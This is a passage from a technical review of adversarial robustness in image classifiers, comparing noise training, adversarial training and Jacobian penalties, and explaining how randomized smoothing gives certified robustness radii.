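$$\frac DR\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta}\,\frac md,$$

where $\zeta\ge1$ depends on $m$ and on how certain the conclusion must be. It is severe when $m$ is small. With $m=1$, $D=0.5$ and $d=3072$, the radius has to be at least 7,680, far larger than the whole space of images. The dependence on $m/d$ arises because a random perturbation travels a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary, and even slight bending adds up over that distance.

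Gaussian noise at a fixed $\sigma$ travels less far and tolerates more curvature, as a short calculation shows. If the boundary bends around the image in every direction with radius $R$, the sideways part of the noise brings it closer by about $\sigma^2d/(2R)$. At $\sigma=0.1$:

- With $R=154$, the effective distance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of crossing rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 100,000.
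- With $R=31$, the effective distance is about zero, and noise crosses half the time.
- With $R=31$ in only 10 of the 3,072 directions and no bending in the rest, the boundary comes closer by less than 0.002, and noise hardly registers the difference.

Real networks seem to resemble the last case. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometry of image classifiers, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe a loss that is almost flat in most input directions and strongly curved in a few. They argue that the many flat directions make networks resistant to random noise and that the few curved ones make them vulnerable to chosen perturbations. The explanation of vulnerability is less secure, because a perfectly flat boundary at 0.5 is just as vulnerable. They acknowledge that vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape, and report only that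 distance and shape seem to be correlated in neural networks.

The evidence for flat boundaries is also indirect. Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate the curvature in thousands of dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly straight except where those of different classes meet. Franceschi and colleagues extended the theory to boundaries that lie between two parallel planes near the image. Their extension correctly predicted how coarsely one can round the pixel values of ImageNet photographs before the classification by VGG-19, a standard network, changes. For most images, it stayed the same after a reduction to 3 bits, or eight brightness levels.

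### How rarely random sampling finds the boundary

Sutton and colleagues ask how likely a random perturbation is to reveal a boundary that a chosen one could reach easily. For a flat boundary at distance $D$ and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\rho\ge D$, they prove that the chance of crossing is at most

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{D^2}{\rho^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

If the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, the bound is 12% with 10 coordinates and less than $10^{-192}$ with 3,072, so random sampling would almost certainly never find a point across the boundary.

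This exponential decline depends on the length of the perturbation staying fixed as $d$ grows. Noise training usually fixes $\sigma$ instead, so $\rho$ grows as $\sigma\sqrt d$ and the bound approaches $\tfrac12e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$. At $D=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, that is about 2 in a million for any large $d$. The rarity then comes from the ratio of $D$ to $\sigma$, not from $d$. Sutton and colleagues caution that perturbations with a fixed size per coordinate behave differently, but they still conclude that defenses based on random sampling need exponentially many samples, which does not hold for noise with a fixed $\sigma$.

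They also show that accuracy, vulnerability and resistance to noise can all be typical of the same classifier. Their model draws each of two classes from its own ball of radius 1 and separates them with a plane halfway between the centers. Take uniform distributions, 3,072 dimensions and centers only 0.2 apart. Two flat discs placed like this would share most of their area, but in so many dimensions the balls share almost none of their volume. The theorems give these results:

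- The plane misclassifies fewer than 1 point in 5 million.
- All but a similarly tiny fraction of points are within 0.2 of the plane, so a chosen perturbation of that length changes their class.
- A random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error with probability of at most about 2 in 100,000.

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its center. The points of each class therefore spread by only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018, along the line between the two centers. Nearly every point is about 0.1 from the boundary, which is small compared with the ball but more than five times the spread. The results extend to other distributions and to boundaries that are moderately warped planes.

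The gap disappears when typical points have no margin. Sutton and colleagues also consider a single ball split into two classes by a plane through its center. Most points are then within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the plane, and a random perturbation of length $\rho$ moves a point toward or away from it by about $\rho/\sqrt d$. Both distances shrink at the same rate as the dimension grows, so the chance of crossing the plane approaches $\arctan(\rho)/\pi$ rather than zero. This is 3% for $\rho=0.1$ and 25% for $\rho=1$. Random noise therefore easily reveals the weakness of this classifier, but not of one whose boundary is close to the data yet several times farther away than the noise moves a point toward it.

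Their experiments on ordinary networks show this gap, but not at the predicted size. On ImageNet, moving along the loss gradient changed ResNet50's prediction for 94% of images. Trying 2,000 random perturbations per image, each about ten times as long as the successful attack, changed the prediction for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images. On the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, random perturbations five times as long as the attack succeeded on about 3% of vulnerable test images, and those ten times as long succeeded on 41%.

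If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations ten times that long would cross it for only about 3 in 100,000 CIFAR-10 images. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the attack tried only one direction per image, so the boundary may be closer than measured. If it were half as far away, each random perturbation of the same length would have about a 1 in 360 chance of crossing it, and at least one of the 2,000 would almost certainly do so.

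## How do noise-trained networks fare under attack?

Noise training gives only weak protection against perturbations chosen by an attacker. It can move the decision boundary somewhat farther from the inputs, which helps against very small perturbations, but adversarial training moves it farther. Studies disagree about the size of the gain, largely because they used different noise levels, attacks and measures of distance. Researchers have also tried changing the average loss to give more weight to rare but harmful perturbations.

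### Handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues compared noise training with adversarial training on MNIST, using networks of maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions of their inputs. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They set that amount to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They trained one network with either +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and +0.25 for each pixel.

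| Training | Errors under attack (%) | Average confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Random ±0.25 | 86.2 | 97.3 |
| Uniform noise | 90.4 | 97.8 |
| Adversarial | 17.9 | 81.4 |

The ±0.25 noise changes each pixel by as much as the attack does, so the noise can produce the attack's pattern. But that pattern is one of $2^{784}$, and the chance of drawing it is about $10^{-236}$. Because random changes mostly cancel, many draws barely change the loss, and some lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hardest examples among the noisy ones.

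The 17.9% error rate probably understates how vulnerable the adversarially trained network is. That network misclassified 19.6% of images when the perturbations were computed for the ordinary network, slightly more than when they were computed for the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker who knows a network should do at least as well as one who uses perturbations computed for a different network, so the single gradient step must have missed some damaging perturbations.

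Random noise can help adversarial training, although it is a poor substitute for it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) evaluates CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. After single-step adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on each coordinate, a network classified 84.9% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Two variants of the training method that add random noise to the image before the gradient step kept 35.8% and 41.7% accuracy under the same attack.

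### Noise training on CIFAR-10

Sutton and colleagues tested noise training on the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes from the previous section, using the same gradient attack with lengths up to 5. With ordinary training, the attack changed the prediction for about 90% of correctly classified test images, averaged over all 45 pairs. (The paper's text gives 79.5%, but the values in its table average 89.8%.) They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to twice as long as the successful attack. Across nine pairs, these changed the prediction for a median of only 0.17% of the vulnerable images.

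For the same nine pairs, they also trained networks with uniform noise on every image. Noise between $-a$ and $a$ has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt3$, and the networks ran without noise at test time. Averaged over the nine pairs, the test results were:

| Noise range | σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct images open to attack (%) | Mean length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 90 | 0.91 |
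| ±0.1 | 0.06 | 92 | 94 | 0.51 |
| ±0.5 | 0.29 | 89 | 93 | 0.82 |
| ±1 | 0.58 | 84 | 90 | 1.01 |

Training with the strongest noise more than doubled the error rate on clean images, from 7% to 16%, and left the attack as successful as before. The share of test images that a network still classified correctly under attack fell from 9.4% to 7.8%. Noise of the same typical length drawn from a ball gave nearly the same results. The largest apparent improvement was on ships and trucks, where the strongest noise reduced the vulnerable share from 78% to 62%, but accuracy on that pair also fell, from 95.8% to 74.6%.

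Sutton and colleagues note that successful attacks seem to become longer as the training noise increases. This is true among the noise-trained networks, but compared with training without noise, weak noise made the attacks much shorter and only the strongest noise made them longer. One possible explanation is that noise training helps this particular attack, which uses only the gradient at the clean image, by making that gradient a better guide to the nearest boundary.

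Strong noise distorts the average attack length in another way, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledge. A less accurate network tends to misclassify the images near the boundary, which are the easiest to attack, and the average excludes misclassified images. The attack lengths are therefore weak evidence of how far noise training moved the boundary.

All the CIFAR-10 networks in the study used dropout, with a drop probability of 0.4 on the convolutional layers, and the attack still succeeded on about 90% of images. The study included no networks without dropout for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether dropout helped a little. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability.

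### Evidence of a moderate gain

Ford and colleagues found more favorable results for noise training, which moderately improved accuracy under attack, though less than adversarial training did. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, choosing a new σ for each image at random between 0 and an upper limit. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of repeated small steps that adversarial training also uses.

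Noise training and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance, as one would expect if each method mainly improves what it trains for.

Ford and colleagues also measured how often noise fooled a network that had trained with noise. In a network trained and tested at $\sigma=0.1$, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. If the boundary is flat, it must then lie within

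$$-0.1\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001)\approx0.31$$

of each of those images. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, changes each one by about 1.4 brightness steps out of 255. So even after noise training, a nearly invisible change would be enough to fool the network on many images.

The connection also works in the other direction. By the isoperimetric inequality from the previous section, a network can keep errors far from most noisy images only if few noisy images are themselves errors. Adversarial training should therefore improve accuracy under random noise, and it did. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, the accuracies in percent were:

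| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

The two methods have similar strengths and weaknesses, including trouble with fog and low contrast. A network trained with noise of σ up to 0.4 had 74.7% accuracy over all corruptions, lower than the ordinary network.

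Ford and colleagues suggest using random noise as a quick check on proposed defenses. They tested several published defenses for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reducing the number of brightness levels, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Earlier research had found that these defenses only made gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the misclassified inputs nearby.

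Noise tolerance is not a reliable check of adversarial robustness on MNIST. An adversarially trained network resisted small adversarial perturbations but classified only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding at 0.5 cancels any change smaller than 0.5, even if an attacker changes every pixel, but the noise pushes about 5% of pixels past that threshold. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, so a network's noise tolerance does not indicate how far images are from the boundary.

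### Why the two studies disagree

The flat-boundary formula shows how both studies can be right. Suppose noise training doubles the σ at which a network makes 1% errors on some image, from 0.1 to 0.2. The distance to the boundary also doubles, from 0.23 to 0.47. An attack of length 0.3 succeeds before noise training but fails after it, while an attack of length 1 succeeds both times. Sutton and colleagues searched up to length 5, so they would count the image as vulnerable either way. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy at small fixed limits, where they could see such a gain.

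The type of limit also matters. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to $\eta$ can reach a flat boundary up to $\eta$ times the ratio $\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2$ from the previous section away. Sutton and colleagues' perturbations follow the gradient, and by their measurements this ratio is about 34. A limit of 2/255 then reaches boundaries up to 0.27 away, and a limit of 8/255 up to 1.07 away. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would stop an attack limited to 2/255 but not one limited to 8/255.

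The training noise also differed, with Sutton and colleagues using the same noise level for every image and Ford and colleagues including many images with little noise. On ImageNet, training with σ up to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%. The networks and tasks differed as well, so no single factor explains the whole disagreement.

Finally, a network can appear more robust when the attack is weaker. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one adversarially trained network had an accuracy at 8/255 of 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. An attack can miss errors that exist, so the weaker attacks in studies of noise training can only overstate robustness.

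### Strong attacks on networks that stay noisy

In 2026, Preble and colleagues used stronger attacks on their clothing classifiers, but these networks keep adding noise to a hidden layer after training. The attacks included AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square, which makes random changes to square patches of the image without using gradients.

When AutoPGD could change each pixel by up to 0.10, networks with unshaped noise classified 26% of images correctly. Noise shaped to match AutoPGD's effect on the hidden layer raised this to 54%. Gaussian noise on the input with $\sigma=0.45$, also left on during testing, did about as well as shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones.

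This noise did not have to match the disturbance exactly, unlike the earlier shaped noise for blur and rotation. Under AutoPGD at a limit of 0.04, noise shaped to match the effect of random Gaussian input noise gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise shaped to match the attack itself. At a limit of 0.18, the noise matched to Gaussian input noise did better, with 33% compared with 25%. Random and adversarial input changes therefore seem to affect this hidden layer along similar directions, which fits the connection Ford and colleagues found.

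Some of the improvement may come from the noise making gradients less reliable for the attack. A network that draws new noise on every run has a different gradient each time, so a step that raises the loss for one draw may not raise it for the next. The Square attack avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients, and against it the shaped noise had an advantage only at the highest attack strengths.

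An attacker can also account for the noise. In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) derived an approximate formula for the loss of a network with noise in its first layer, and used its gradient to attack such a network on MNIST. The attack took only a single step, yet at $\sigma=0.6$ the noisy network was almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one. None of these results measures what noise training achieves once the noise is switched off.

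### Making the average stricter

Rare harmful perturbations hardly affect the average loss, and training on the worst of several noise vectors drawn for each example helps very little in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation as long as the noise moves about $55\sigma$ toward a flat boundary if it is aimed straight at it, while the best of 1,000 Gaussian draws typically moves only about $3.2\sigma$ in that direction.

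Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), propose a continuous scale between the two extremes. For perturbations $\delta$ drawn from an allowed set, the measure is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ the measure is the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the set. Suppose the loss is 1 for 3 perturbations in 10 million and 0 for the rest. The measure is then 0.0000003 at $q=1$, about 0.22 at $q=10$ and about 0.86 at $q=100$.

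A large $q$ gives rare errors more weight but does not make them easier to find. In this example, random sampling would need over 3 million draws on average to find one harmful perturbation, and its estimate would be zero for every $q$ until then. Rice and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one perturbation to another and spends more time where the loss is high. They present the scale mainly as a way to measure robustness.

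*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al.) changes the training objective instead. The new objective is the largest loss that remains after excluding the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, and it becomes the worst-case objective as $\rho$ approaches zero. Because this loss is hard to minimize directly, the method minimizes an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations.

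*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints this work, describes two theoretical advantages of probabilistic robustness over adversarial robustness. In the high-dimensional settings it studies, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on clean data as the best possible classifier, but an adversarially robust one cannot. Learning a probabilistically robust classifier also takes no more examples than ordinary training, whereas adversarial learning can take arbitrarily many.

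These advantages come with a much weaker requirement. For a flat boundary, a CIFAR-10 image and perturbations spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the worst-case objective requires the boundary to be at least 1 away from the image. But only 1% of these perturbations move the image more than 0.042 toward the boundary, so a distance of 0.042 is enough when the ignored fraction is $\rho=1\%$. Ignoring only one perturbation in a million raises the required distance to 0.086. This robustness is useful against random disturbances that must rarely cause errors, but an attacker can choose a perturbation from the ignored fraction.

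### Training without drawing noise

Arous and colleagues also used their formula for training. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the first layer's values before the activation function, then approximates how the mean and variance pass through the later layers. The training loss combines the squared error of the mean output with the probability that the correct output exceeds each of the others. Training requires no random draws, and the finished network runs without noise. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ made the network more resistant to PGD.

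The paper claims that this robustness is similar to that from adversarial training, but it compares only how clean accuracy on MNIST falls as the training noise or the adversarial perturbations grow, and it says this comparison is not quantitative. Two methods can both trade accuracy for robustness and still differ greatly in how robust they make a network. The networks were also small, and the only attacks used were PGD and the fast gradient sign method.

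The derivation also has problems. Arous and colleagues state that the variance of the outputs depends only on σ, but each layer multiplies the noise by its weights, so the variance depends on the weights too. This dependence produces the slope term in ordinary noise training. Their gradient formula for the last layer includes the dependence, which contradicts their earlier statement. For a ReLU whose input averages zero, they set the mean output to 0 and the variance to $\sigma^2$, but the correct values are about $0.40\sigma$ and $0.34\sigma^2$.

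Another weakness of hidden noise is that the network can avoid its effect by enlarging its hidden values. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this with adversarial perturbations of hidden layers, in networks whose hidden units had no upper limit, and usually found it better to perturb the input. Preble and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the layers before the noise.

### Does the choice of norm matter?

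As the previous section showed, the slope term and a Euclidean attacker depend on different properties of the Jacobian, so a penalty on the property that the attacker uses might work better. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, compared four ways of measuring the Jacobian of the logits, adding the square of each to the training loss:

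- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its square has the same form as the slope term for squared error.
- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which determines the damage from a Euclidean attack.
- The infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.
- The two-to-infinity norm, their own proposal, is the length of the longest row. Their matrix has one row per input coordinate, so this measures the influence of the single most influential coordinate.

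In the networks trained on CIFAR-100 without any of these penalties, the sum of the squared singular values was about 32 times the largest squared singular value, so only about 3% of what the Frobenius penalty measures comes from the most sensitive direction. In theory, this gives the spectral penalty an advantage against Euclidean attacks.

The experiments did not show a similar advantage, although they used attacks with a per-coordinate limit. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy under two steps of PGD at 2/255 was:

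| Penalty | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2 ± 0.1 |
| Frobenius | 20.7 ± 0.5 |
| Spectral | 20.0 ± 0.5 |
| Infinity | 19.7 ± 1.0 |
| Two-to-infinity | 23.4 ± 0.7 |

Only the two-to-infinity norm made a clear difference. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same attack was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. Under the fast gradient sign method, however, the Frobenius penalty lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 23.5%. With attacks this weak, whether a penalty helps can depend on the attack.

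It is not obvious why the two-to-infinity norm did best. It limits the damage from an attacker whose absolute changes are capped in total, and who does best by changing a single coordinate, but the attacks in the experiment allowed a small change to every coordinate. The quality of the estimates may have contributed, because the researchers used one product with the Jacobian to estimate the Frobenius norm, three for the spectral and infinity norms, and five for the two-to-infinity norm.

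The differences between norms are small compared with the accuracy lost. With the best penalty on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 75% on clean images to 14.5% under attack. On the easier CIFAR-10 task, the single-step adversarial training methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had about 90% accuracy on clean images and kept 71% to 76% under the much stronger AutoAttack, at the same limit of 2/255.

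## How does randomized smoothing turn average behaviour into a worst-case guarantee?

Randomized smoothing adds noise at prediction time and returns the class that the base network chooses most often. However irregular the network is, a small shift of the input can change each class's share of the votes only by a limited amount. If one class leads by a wide enough margin, no perturbation within a computable distance can change the result. The guarantee applies to the vote, and the base network alone can still fail within that distance.

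### From averaging the loss to averaging the prediction

Noise training averages the loss but deploys the base network without noise, so a low average says little about the loss at any single point. Smoothing deploys the average itself. Let $f(x)$ now stand for the class that the base network predicts, instead of a numerical output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

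$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),$$

the class with the highest probability when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the input. To change $g(x)$, it is not enough for an attacker to find one nearby point where $f$ is wrong. The attacker has to move the input so that $f$ is wrong on a large share of the noisy copies around the new position.

Averaging the loss and averaging the prediction give different results even for the same noise. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.01 on the other half. The average cross-entropy loss is 2.36. The average probability is 0.455, which gives a loss of 0.79.

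### The certified radius

Let $A$ be the class with the most votes at $x$, let $p_A$ be its probability under the noise, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns $A$ at every point closer to $x$ than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 2 at 0.977 and about $-2$ at 0.023. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.8$ and $p_B=0.15$, the certified radius is about 0.47. With only two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

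The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier. Its formula uses only the two probabilities, so the theorem applies to a network of any size or architecture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this property "black-box".

If the error rate under noise is $\mu=1-p_A$, the two-class formula equals $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is the distance to a flat boundary that Ford and colleagues tested. For the smoothed classifier, it is a proven lower bound on the distance to its decision boundary, whatever the shape of the base network's boundary.

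### Why no perturbation can do more

The noisy copies of an input $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution centered on $x$. Adding a fixed perturbation $\delta$ to the input moves the center to $x+\delta$ and leaves the distribution otherwise unchanged. The regions where the network predicts each class stay the same, so the perturbation affects the vote only by shifting the distribution.

The move makes some points more likely and others less likely. For a point $z$, the ratio of its density in the new cloud to its density in the old one is

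$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. Points far along that direction gain probability, and points on the opposite side lose it.

Of all regions that have probability $p_A$ in the old cloud, the one with the least probability in the new cloud consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points fill a half-space $H$, which is everything on one side of a plane at right angles to $\delta$.

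No region $S$ with the same probability as $H$ in the old cloud loses more probability than $H$ in the new one. If $S$ differs from $H$, it lacks a piece of $H$ and contains a piece outside $H$ that is equally likely in the old cloud. Points outside $H$ have higher ratios than points inside it, so the outside piece is the more likely of the two in the new cloud, and $S$ keeps at least as much probability as $H$. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions produced a sample.

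The rest is a calculation in one dimension. The plane that bounds $H$ lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. Moving the center of the cloud by $\lVert\delta\rVert$ brings it $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to the plane. Class $A$ therefore keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

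Any other class starts with a probability of at most $p_B$ and gains the most if its region is a half-space on the far side. Its new probability is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class $A$ is still the most probable class if its lower bound exceeds this upper bound. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, we can compare its arguments, and the condition becomes $\lVert\delta\rVert<R$.

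The proof uses probabilities over all noisy inputs, including any that a system discards before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a filter that rejects nine out of ten noisy inputs. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the surviving inputs vote for $A$. A noisy input then has a 0.09 probability of surviving and voting for $A$, and a 0.01 probability of surviving and voting for $B$. Putting these probabilities into the general formula gives a valid radius of $0.49\sigma$. Putting 0.9 into the two-class formula would give $1.28\sigma$, but the prediction can change inside that radius.

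### What smoothing changes and what it leaves alone

Take an image 0.5 away from a flat boundary between two classes, with $\sigma=0.25$. The boundary is two standard deviations away, so the vote share of the correct class is

$$p_A=\Phi(2)\approx0.977,$$

and the certified radius is $0.25\times2=0.5$, exactly the distance to the boundary. The choice of $\sigma$ makes no difference. At $\sigma=0.5$ the vote share falls to $\Phi(1)\approx0.841$, but the radius is still 0.5.

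Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing doesn't change such a classifier's predictions. When the boundary is flat, smoothing therefore measures existing robustness but adds none, and a perturbation slightly longer than 0.5 can change both classifiers' predictions.

Smoothing helps where the decision boundary is irregular. Suppose the earlier CIFAR-10 network misclassifies only the inputs in a ball that begins 0.1 from the image. At $\sigma=0.1$, noisy inputs almost never land in the ball, even if an attacker moves the image to the ball's center. So the smoothed classifier withstands every perturbation, even though one barely longer than 0.1 makes the base network fail.

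The certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. In a one-dimensional example by Cohen and colleagues with $\sigma=1$, the base classifier predicts class 2 between $-0.61$ and $0.61$ and class 1 everywhere else. At $x=0$, class 1 receives 54% of the vote, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But moving away from zero in either direction increases class 1's share, so the smoothed prediction never changes.

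Certifying a radius larger than $R$ requires more information about the base network than $p_A$ and $p_B$. For every perturbation longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same two probabilities at $x$ whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. Its class regions are the half-spaces from the proof.

Real networks seem to be robust somewhat beyond the certified radius $R$. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a successful perturbation within $1.5R$ for 17% of the certified images and within $2R$ for 53%. These figures probably understate the classifier's vulnerability, because the attack tried to raise the base network's average loss under noise. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue that an attacker should instead raise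 the loss of the average prediction, a distinction they describe as crucial in practice.

### A limit on slope for any base network

Salman and colleagues give a second proof, which connects smoothing to the slope penalties of earlier sections. Let $h$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as a network's score for one class, or a function that jumps from 0 to 1 where the predicted class changes. Let $\hat h(x)=\mathbb{E}\,h(x+\varepsilon)$ be its average under the noise. Then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, in every direction and at every input.

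The proof again looks for the worst case. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the slope of the average is

$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\,(u\cdot\varepsilon)\big].$$

For a given average $\hat h(x) = p$, this slope is largest when $h$ is 1 where $u\cdot\varepsilon$ is greatest and 0 elsewhere, so the region where $h$ is 1 is again a half-space. The largest slope is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so by the chain rule the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ is at most $1/\sigma$.

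A perturbation $\delta$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the leading class's vote share by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}$ of any other class's share by at most the same amount. The leading class therefore stays ahead as long as $2\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma < \Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$, which gives a certified radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

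Smoothing sets a hard limit on steepness, unlike the slope term in noise training. This limit holds however the base network was trained, with or without noise.

The transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$ makes the guarantee considerably stronger. The average $\hat h$ itself can have a slope of up to about $0.40/\sigma$. If the vote share in the flat-boundary example fell at that rate all the way from 0.977 to 0.5, the certified radius would be only 0.30. But the maximum rate applies only near a share of 0.5. At 0.977, the steepest possible slope is about $0.054/\sigma$, so a nearly unanimous vote can change only slowly at first. (Salman and colleagues print the plain limit as about $0.80/\sigma$, twice the best possible value, because their proof does not use the fact that $h$ is never negative.)

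### Earlier certificates

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced a defense called PixelDP. Differential privacy adds randomness to a calculation on a database so that changing one record has little effect on the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With suitable noise, a perturbation $\delta$ up to a chosen size can then change the network's average score $\hat y_k$ for each class $k$ only within the limits

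$$\hat y_k(x)\le e^{\beta}\,\hat y_k(x+\delta)+\gamma,$$

and the same inequality holds with $x$ and $x+\delta$ exchanged. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the privacy guarantee. If the leading class's average score is far enough ahead, these limits rule out a change of prediction. PixelDP can also add its noise after an early layer of the network, provided that the layers before the noise have limited sensitivity to the input. It worked with Google's Inception network on ImageNet, while earlier certified defenses had handled only small networks and datasets.

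*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained a larger radius by using the Rényi divergence to measure how much the two noise clouds differ. Passing both clouds through the same network cannot increase this divergence, so the distance between the inputs limits how much the votes can differ. Li and colleagues emphasize that their method needs noise at test time, and they do not claim that training a network to be stable under noise makes it robust to attacks by itself.

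For the flat boundary at distance 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, Lecuyer and colleagues' guarantee gives a radius of about 0.13, Li and colleagues' about 0.41, and Cohen and colleagues' exactly 0.5. All three guarantees apply to the same vote and differ only in how tightly their proofs bound the effect of moving the noise cloud.

### Voting, estimating and abstaining

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use separate procedures for making and certifying predictions.

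To make a prediction, the program runs the base network on $n$ noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for each class. It returns the leading class only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the top two classes are equally likely, and otherwise it abstains. The probability of returning a class other than $g(x)$ is at most a chosen number $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 100 votes split between two classes, the program returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes.

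To certify a prediction, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most common class as its guess for $A$.
2. It draws a new and much larger set, typically 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for that class. Using the first set again would bias the estimate upward, because the program chose the class for having many votes in that set.
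3. It computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, a number that exceeds the true $p_A$ with probability at most $\alpha$.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise it abstains.

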